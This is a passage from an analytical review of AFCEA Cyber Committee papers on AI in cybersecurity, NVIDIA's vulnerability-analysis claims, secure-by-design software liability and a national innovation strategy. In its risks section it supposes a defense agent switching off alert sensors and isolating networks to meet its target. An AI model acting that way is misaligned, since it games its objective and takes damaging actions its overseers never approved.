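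The remaining company cases are harder to check because the notes for Cisco, CrowdStrike and IBM give a title and "Retrieved from" the company's name, but no web address. One IBM case appears under "insider threat", although the investigation found that someone had compromised the employee's credentials, which suggests an outsider. In the CrowdStrike case, the company's software stops a new strain of ransomware. The paper does not mention that a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, three months before publication.

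The paper's last appendix summarizes work by the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University. Its researchers wanted rigorous tests of language models on realistic security tasks, with experts overseeing the results, a standard that few of the company cases would meet.

### Where "four times faster" came from

According to Farrell and colleagues, NVIDIA's technology lets analysts investigate software vulnerabilities four times faster on average. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up relevant documents before it answers. Their footnote leads to NVIDIA's general explanation of that technique, but the claim comes from another NVIDIA post, *Bolstering Cybersecurity*. That post is from November 2023, according to *Morpheus*, NVIDIA's index of its posts on the product.

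NVIDIA wrote that its method "enabled analysts to investigate individual CVEs 4X faster, on average". CVEs are entries in a public database of known security flaws. NVIDIA did not say how many analysts or flaws it had studied, how long the work took before, or whether the analysts reached the right answers. Farrell and colleagues copied the sentence almost word for word but changed "enabled" to "enables", which presents one company's experience as a general property of the product.

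NVIDIA later made much larger claims. In March 2024, its *Safe and Found* promised results in seconds instead of hours or days, with accuracy "matching the results of most human experts", but gave no data on accuracy. It also named CrowdStrike as a partner, so two of the companies in AFCEA's appendix were working together on this kind of tool.

The most detailed account is NVIDIA's *Applying Generative AI for CVE Analysis at an Enterprise Scale*, from May 2024. It describes software that takes a list of flaws from an ordinary scanner and writes a checklist for each one. An AI agent then works through the checklist to find out whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. For example, a flaw in a Java file is harmless if the package has nothing that can run Java. The agent needed about 41 model queries per flaw.

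NVIDIA timed this on a package with 20 flaws. The software took 2,842 seconds when it handled tasks one after another and 305 seconds when it ran them in parallel, which is 9.3 times as fast. Both times are for the same software, so they are not evidence that AI is faster than an analyst.

The timings help explain how NVIDIA could claim both "four times faster" and "hours or days to seconds". Running in parallel, the software spent about 15 seconds on each flaw. An analyst then reviewed the result and made a recommendation, which a colleague checked. If an investigation once took two hours, a fourfold improvement would still leave 30 minutes, nearly all of it human work. The larger claim probably counts only the software's time, although the software may also have improved between the two posts. The fourfold figure would be more relevant to an agency deciding how many analysts to hire, but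 NVIDIA didn't explain how it got that figure.

### Mistakes about laws and dates

Farrell and colleagues also made mistakes they could have caught by checking public records. They write that Washington State enacted SB 5116 "to leverage AI in reducing greenhouse gas emissions", but it is a clean electricity law that does not involve AI. Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report E2SSB 5116* (2019) explains that utilities had to stop using coal power by the end of 2025, must make their sales carbon neutral from 2030, and must supply only clean electricity by 2045.

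The mistake may come from confusing the law that passed with a later AI bill that failed, since Washington reuses bill numbers. Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 5116* (2022) describes the later bill, which proposed making agencies report on the automated systems they use to make decisions about people and having a review board check the reports. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists that bill as dead after a Senate committee took no action on it in February 2022.

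The paper's footnote on the National Security Agency's AI Security Center is dated 2021, but Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced the center on September 28, 2023, according to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (2023) and the Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). Other notes have similar problems, including one that cites a page from 2020 for the US AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in late 2023. The authors also print an unsourced quotation in which Shalanda Young, then head of OMB, appears to praise her own memo as "a significant step forward". Their next paragraph opens in almost the same words, so the quotation may be their summary rather than anything Young said.

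The authors expected the EU's AI Act to treat cybersecurity tools as likely high-risk systems, with strict duties for their makers, a reading that could have cost a company money. Under recital 55 of the final Act, however, components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure, which removes the most obvious reason to classify them as high-risk. The authors knew that the Act had entered into force in August 2024 but still cited the 2021 proposal.

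The wrong dates hardly weaken the advice, but they suggest that nobody checked the references before AFCEA sent the paper to officials. Readers therefore have reason to doubt the cases they cannot trace.

### The risks it covers and one it leaves out

Farrell and colleagues are not uncritical of AI. They name several ways in which it could make security worse:

- **Attacks on models.** An adversary could hack or manipulate an AI system, or trick it into misreading what it sees.
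- **Hallucination.** A system could draw false conclusions that lead to severe damage to infrastructure or loss of life.
- **Overreliance.** If people depend on AI too heavily, a failure or compromise could be critical.
- **Escalation.** Countries could enter an arms race, or an automated defense could provoke a conflict that nobody intended.
- **Use by attackers.** Criminals and hostile states could use AI to find unknown flaws and write malware that changes quickly.

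Attackers have since adopted ARTEX, which a Darktrace article describes as an open-source framework that splits an attacker's goal into tasks for a team of AI agents. The FBI has documented its use at every stage of an attack, and some intruders gained privileged access in less than three hours.

The authors do not discuss AI systems that pursue goals their operators did not intend. This is a serious gap because they write at some length about autonomous cyber defense agents, which can respond to attacks without waiting for a person. They want policies that keep these agents effective, secure and ethical, but they attribute failure only to malfunction, bad information or enemy interference. An agent could also do the wrong thing while working as it was trained to. One trained to reduce the number of security alerts, for instance, might switch off the sensors that produce them. Better protection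 against hackers would not prevent that, and an agent that can cut off users and isolate parts of a network could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed.

### What happened to the policies

Much of the paper's advice depended on Biden administration policies, which the next administration soon changed. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the government's main order on safe AI, on January 20, 2025. The Republican platform had promised this in July 2024, but Farrell and colleagues did not warn that the order might not last.

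In April 2025, OMB replaced memo M-24-10 with M-25-21, which put more emphasis on rapid adoption but kept the chief AI officers and still required testing and impact assessments for "high-impact" uses of AI. The paper's advice on governance therefore remained more applicable than the order behind it.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center remained part of NIST, so infrastructure operators who wanted to follow the paper's advice on standards could still contact it. Farrell and colleagues had also endorsed two bills, one on AI standards and one to give researchers computing power and data, but neither passed before the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

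### The 2026 paper on cyber warfare

The committee returned to AI in May 2026 with *The Evolving State of Cyber Warfare*. According to AFCEA's *From the Desk of the Cyber Committee, September 2026* (2026), the paper covers AI, autonomous systems, critical infrastructure, quantum computing and the cyber workforce. Its contributors believe that technology is changing faster than policy, military doctrine and organizations can adapt, and that cyber warfare now reaches into civilian organizations and homes. The paper also includes case studies, a discussion of ethics and a list of actions for cyber leaders, but AFCEA's summary does not describe any of the cases or actions.

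This time AFCEA published most of the contributors' affiliations. The contributors include Gilberto Perez, an Air Force lieutenant colonel; Dean Fox of the contractor Amentum; and Diane Janosek, a board member of Capitol Technology University. Tarrazzia Martin, whom AFCEA calls a "senior federal technology leader", also worked on the 2024 paper. Some of the advice AFCEA sends to the government may therefore come from people who work in government.

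### How an official could use these papers

A new chief AI officer could learn a fair amount from the 2024 paper in an hour. It brings together the main federal policies of its time, explains what security companies say AI can do, and lists risks to raise with a supplier. Finding all of that separately would take days. The officer would still need to check whether each policy was in force, and check any fact about a law against the original before repeating it.

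The paper doesn't help an agency choose a product or decide whether AI would protect it better than its current tools. To find out, the agency could run a new tool alongside its current one on the same traffic for a few months and have its own analysts count the attacks each caught, the attacks each missed and the false alarms. The committee would be well placed to organize such a trial and publish the results, because AFCEA's members include many of the companies and agencies that would need to take part.

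## Papers that argue for new policy: secure software and a national innovation strategy

The Cyber Committee has also written papers that propose new measures, such as a security standard, legal protection for software makers or a White House council. These papers contain few forecasts to check or cases to trace, so a reader has to judge whether the argument is coherent and whether anyone in government acted on it.

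The main paper on software is "Secure by Design—Next Steps", from 2025. Software is secure by design if its maker builds security in from the start, so that customers don't have to add it later. According to AFCEA's *Secure By Design*, the committee believes that companies can make high-quality software but that the industry, which includes some of AFCEA's own members, has "strongly resisted being accountable" for it.

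AFCEA's *From the Desk of the Cyber Committee, August 2025* (2025), which introduced the paper to members, opens by claiming that a ransomware attack occurs every 11 seconds. That would be about 2.9 million attacks a year. AFCEA cited no source, and the figure matches a forecast for 2021 that the research company Cybersecurity Ventures made in 2019.

### Why certification failed the first time

The committee traces the history of secure software to the 1970s. Its main example is the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, which certified systems in the 1980s and early 1990s. The center's criteria, nicknamed the Orange Book, ran from class D, for minimal protection, to class A1, which required the maker to formally verify the design. According to AFCEA, weaknesses in these early efforts meant that software security received much less attention for decades after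 the center closed. AFCEA's summary does not name the weaknesses.

Lipner (2024), in *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, explains that until the early 1990s, experts concentrated on secure design and assumed that programmers could implement a good design correctly. Researchers then found that programmers everywhere were making the same dangerous mistakes. The most common are memory safety errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory reserved for it. These errors account for around 70% of reported flaws in major products, and a certificate for good design offers little protection against them.

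Certification could also take years, by which time the maker might be selling a newer version. The government tried again in 2004 with a plan to evaluate how companies developed their software, but gave up because the work was difficult and officials doubted they could find enough skilled evaluators. In Lipner's view, outside certification has worked only for narrow, well-defined features such as encryption.

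AFCEA's claim of "decades" of neglect may be an exaggeration. Lipner himself created Microsoft's secure development program after customers and the press complained about the company's products in the early 2000s. But the history supports the committee's wish for a testable standard.

### Four recommendations that build on one another

The committee made four recommendations:

1. **Write a first standard.** It should set priorities for how companies develop software, and be measurable.
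2. **Require proof.** Companies should show through objective test results that they comply. This is impossible without a standard to test against.
3. **Get customers to ask for it.** Government agencies and other buyers should demand the proof before they purchase. Without test results, they would have only the seller's word.
4. **Protect companies that comply.** They should get a safe harbor, or legal protection from liability. A court would need the proof from the second step to decide who qualifies.

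Suppose the standard prohibited default passwords that users cannot change. A tester could install the product and try to change the password, and a buyer could ask for the result. If hackers later got in through another flaw, the maker could cite its compliance as a defense.

The first two steps do not fully match, because the standard covers the process of making software, while many tests examine the finished product. A company can follow a good process and still ship a serious flaw. Lipner notes that a company's bug-tracking records can show whether it did the work its process required, but judging whether the process was good is much harder.

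The fourth step, which AFCEA calls "safe harbor indemnity", also has a gap, because a safe harbor and an indemnity are different. A safe harbor frees the company from having to pay, so the hacked customer bears the loss. With an indemnity, someone else covers the company's loss, but AFCEA does not identify who that would be in its summary. Either one is valuable only to a company that might otherwise have to pay, so the fourth step needs a credible threat of liability, which none of the first three creates.

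### The risk of a weak standard

The committee wants the software industry to take the lead in defining a standard of "reasonableness". Negligence cases usually depend on whether a company took reasonable care, so companies would be writing the test that protects them from lawsuits and would have an obvious reason to make it easy. The committee itself complains that the industry has resisted accountability, which is a good argument against giving the industry this job.

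Attaching the safe harbor to a first standard makes the problem worse. Lipner describes an alternative proposed by James Dempsey, which has two levels. The lower is a list of flaws that software should never have, and a company whose product has one is liable for the resulting harm. The upper is a demanding set of best practices, and a company that meets it earns a safe harbor. A company between the two can defend its decisions in court. The committee would grant the safe harbor for meeting the "initial" standard, which is likely to be closer to Dempsey's lower level. Lipner warns that software that just meets such a minimum "could still be woefully vulnerable".

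A more demanding standard also has problems. Dempsey admired Microsoft's 168-page development guide from 2011, but Lipner points out that it listed 32 errors to fix as reported by one feature of Visual Studio 2008, a programming tool that Microsoft has long since replaced. The list would not help a company using other tools or languages. For *"Security by Design" in Practice*, Lostri and Sherman (2024) interviewed experts at organizations including Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, who broadly agreed on what security by design means but much less on how to do it. Ghaffari-Tabrizi, Sherman and Rosenzweig, looking back on two years of research in this area, also stress that metrics are hard to develop.

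The committee's best argument is that software companies could act faster than Congress, because they have the engineers who know which practices work and could agree on a short list before hearings ended. Measurable tests would also make a weak standard easier to spot. A government standard would not necessarily be strict. In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Choi (2024) argues that NIST's existing guidance is too permissive and open-ended to serve as a legal standard of care.

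On balance, the first three recommendations are much stronger than the fourth. Buyers can ignore a weak industry standard or ask for more, but a customer who loses the right to sue has no such choice. A narrower safe harbor could cover only the flaws that the standard addresses and expire whenever the standard changes. Outside checks would also help. Tschider (2024), in *Will a Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Raise All Boats?*, suggests using public auditors to strengthen assessments.

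Lipner would drop liability altogether and instead have companies that sell to the government attest that they follow NIST's secure development practices, publish their processes in detail, and face occasional audits. He worries that lawsuits would divert money from engineers to lawyers. He also runs SAFECode, an industry nonprofit, so his preference suits the companies that liability would hit. Part of his technical case may be out of date. In 2024 he emphasized how many flaws testing tools miss and how many false alarms they raise. EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, from November 2026, describes an alarming six-month rise in the discovery of flaws, driven by AI systems that are especially good at finding them. If companies can use the same systems before release, it will be harder for them to argue that they could not have found a flaw.

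### US policy on software liability in 2026

Others had proposed a safe harbor for software before the committee did. *Industry awaits details on software liability legislation under Biden national cyber strategy* (Friedman, 2023) reports that the Biden administration, in its 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, promised to work with Congress on "legislation establishing liability for software products and services". Pillsbury's *Biden Administration Proposes Cyber Strategy Shift* explains that Congress would restrict software makers' ability to limit their liability, while makers that met certain standards would get a safe harbor.

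The 2023 plan therefore included a threat of liability, which the committee's fourth recommendation lacks. It also cited NIST's practices as a basis for the safe harbor, whereas the committee wanted industry to go first. SecurityWeek predicted at the time that business and Republicans in Congress would resist, and the administration left office without a liability law.

The Trump administration released its own cyber strategy on March 6, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy*, 2026). It has about three pages of substance, compared with 34 in the 2023 strategy, and proposes no new liability for American companies (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"*, 2026). Mayer Brown (2026) quotes a promise to "address liability", but the phrase appears in a passage about reducing the burden of regulation, so it may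 well mean less liability rather than more.

The administration has also reversed a Biden-era effort to set stricter security requirements for companies that sell software to the government. The reversal weakens the committee's third recommendation, because the government is the customer best placed to demand proof. It also undermines Lipner's alternative.

Congress is moving in several directions at once:

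- Companies that share data about cyber threats have legal protection under a 2015 law, but only until December 11, 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. The law does not protect the makers of insecure software.
- EPIC, a privacy group, opposes a Senate telecommunications bill that it says would limit both the liability of major technology firms and states' power to act against them.
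- Senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI models when someone misuses them, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports. A House Democrat has also drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

None of this amounts to a general federal law on liability for insecure software. Customers mostly depend on their contracts, which often limit what they can recover, though courts sometimes allow them to pursue more. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta Air Lines proceed with most of its lawsuit against CrowdStrike over the faulty update of July 2024.

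### The National Innovation Strategy

The committee's broadest policy paper began in 2023, when one member, James Craft, reviewed earlier innovation plans and decided that the country needed a new one. Craft was a senior adviser at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal human resources agency, but took the idea to the committee in a personal capacity, according to AFCEA's *On Point*. He led the work with Henry Costa. They gathered experts from government, industry and academia, met monthly, and put a draft through two rounds of review in 2024.

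AFCEA's *National Innovation Strategy* (2024) appeared on November 19, two weeks after the presidential election. AFCEA (2024) described it as a blueprint of more than 100 pages with goals and measurable objectives for all branches of government, but most of the tasks in the main text go to the executive branch, some go to Congress, and none go to the courts. AFCEA also asked that only US entities and allies use the paper, which is hard to enforce because it announced the paper by press release.

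Craft and his colleagues set four goals for the next five years:

- **Leadership:** rank first in the Global Innovation Index, and stay ahead in AI, quantum computing and biotechnology.
- **Security:** protect critical infrastructure better.
- **Prosperity:** support growth and jobs through innovation, with appropriate regulation.
- **Rights:** protect privacy and civil liberties as technology advances.

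Only the index ranking has an obvious threshold for success, and the committee misread the trend behind it. The United States had risen to third from tenth in 2012, and Switzerland had led the index every year since 2011. The committee wrote instead that the United States had slipped from first place to third, and Craft cited this as evidence that the innovation system had deteriorated.

To carry out the strategy, the committee proposed a National Innovation Council chaired by the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Its members would include officials from agencies and from state and local government, industry leaders and academics. A Federal Innovation Fund would back riskier projects, particularly those stuck between the laboratory and the market. The committee also called for more research funding, tax credits and simpler applications for federal grants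 and contracts. Many of AFCEA's corporate members would benefit from these measures, none of which has a cost estimate in the main text.

The monitoring plan has more than 30 measures under seven headings, including patents filed, response times to cyberattacks, the number of international agreements and surveys of business satisfaction. None has a starting figure or a target, although the committee told the council to collect baseline data and set indicators later. Some could reward the wrong thing, such as the count of new rules that "reduce barriers to innovation", which does not measure whether the old rules prevented harm. Critical services should have a "secure environment" by 2028, one of the few firm dates, but the committee did not define the term.

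The passages on AI are short. The committee expected better reasoning, creativity and problem-solving, and called artificial general intelligence "a formidable challenge". It listed systems that are biased or "do not align with human values" under AI misuse, and proposed monitoring and regulation in response. "Misuse" is the wrong heading for this danger, but the committee at least recognized it here, which it did not do in its other AI paper that autumn. The committee also warned that regulating against unknown risks can stifle innovation, but did not explain how officials should decide when an AI risk justifies a rule.

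The strategy is more candid than the AI paper in that its examples of government bets include failures, such as the solar company Solyndra and the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that Congress canceled as costs rose.

### Advice for a new president and for company boards

"Key Cyber Issues and Recommendations: A Way Forward" also addressed an incoming administration. AFCEA's *Whole-of-Nation Cybersecurity Approach Needed* is undated, but it mentions reported attempts to disrupt the election, which suggests the 2016–17 transition. The paper's authors were Christina Ayiotis, a cyber attorney; Barbara Fast, a retired Army major general; and Samuel Visner, who later contributed to the 2024 AI paper.

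They made three recommendations. The government should treat cyber as part of its wider strategy, including diplomacy, the military and trade, and should decide what counts as war in cyberspace. Government and companies should share information about threats, flaws and good practice. The country should also define cyber careers clearly, from entry level to senior executive. They mentioned AI only briefly, as one of several important technologies. AFCEA's *Key Cyber Issues and Recommendations* adds the complaint that agencies' cyber strategies did not fit together. The diagnosis was reasonable, but Congress had already passed the threat-sharing law in December 2015, so part of the second recommendation concerned making an existing policy work.

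In August 2024, the committee wrote for companies instead of officials. *Cybersecurity in the Boardroom* (Johnson, Craft and colleagues, 2024) urged companies to put cyber experts on their boards. A year earlier, the Securities and Exchange Commission had dropped a proposal to make public companies disclose their directors' cyber expertise. Companies could follow the committee's advice without a new law. The four authors, including Gilligan, belong to the profession that would fill those seats, although this does not make the advice wrong.

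### Whether the government used any of the papers

Searches for the papers' titles found no government document that cites any of them. A full search of laws, hearings and speeches might still find a citation, and officials can use an idea without crediting its source. For now, there is no documented case of the government adopting a recommendation from a committee paper.

Officials heard about some of the work. AFCEA's panel slides, also titled *National Innovation Strategy* (2024), list speakers from the National Science Foundation, the Defense Information Systems Agency and the Patent and Trademark Office at a session on the draft that March. Horne's *Driving National Innovation* describes a later panel with Craft and Russell Miller of the Defense Acquisition University. Craft also said that some people involved were talking to both presidential campaigns. He wanted the new president to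 appoint a federal chief innovation officer within four weeks and quickly publish a version of the strategy, but there is no sign that either happened. The administration's 2026 budget request would have cut the National Science Foundation's funding by more than half, the opposite of what the committee had advised, but Congress rejected most of the cut.

Several government policies resemble the advice in "Secure by Design—Next Steps", but the dates suggest that the paper did not prompt them. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published its own secure-by-design principles with nine other agencies in April 2023, more than two years before AFCEA promoted the paper. In August 2024, CISA and the FBI published a guide to help buyers demand secure software. A U.S. House hearing record shows that Congress was also discussing the subject before 2025, and the chairman at the hearing said the program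 had succeeded because it was voluntary. GovConWire reports that CISA will hold developers to the security clauses in its contracts. This is close to the paper's third recommendation, but it also follows naturally from CISA's earlier work.

The closest match came from outside government. In October 2025, the Center for Internet Security and SAFECode's *CIS, SAFECode Launch Secure by Design Guide to Help Developers* (2025) announced a guide to assessing how companies develop software. The guide includes ways to check a company's claims against evidence, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Strengthening Software Assurance Across Government Systems*. Gilligan's organization helped write it, so the committee's ideas may well have influenced it.

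The White House request that Gilligan recalled is still the most likely case of influence on government. By his account, it came in about 2017 or 2018, and the White House published a National Cyber Strategy in September 2018. The timing is consistent with influence, but many other groups were also advising on the subject.

This kind of influence can be easy to trace. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up, recommended a national cyber director, and Congress created the post in its next defense authorization act. The commission had four sitting members of Congress, who could turn its recommendations into legislation themselves.
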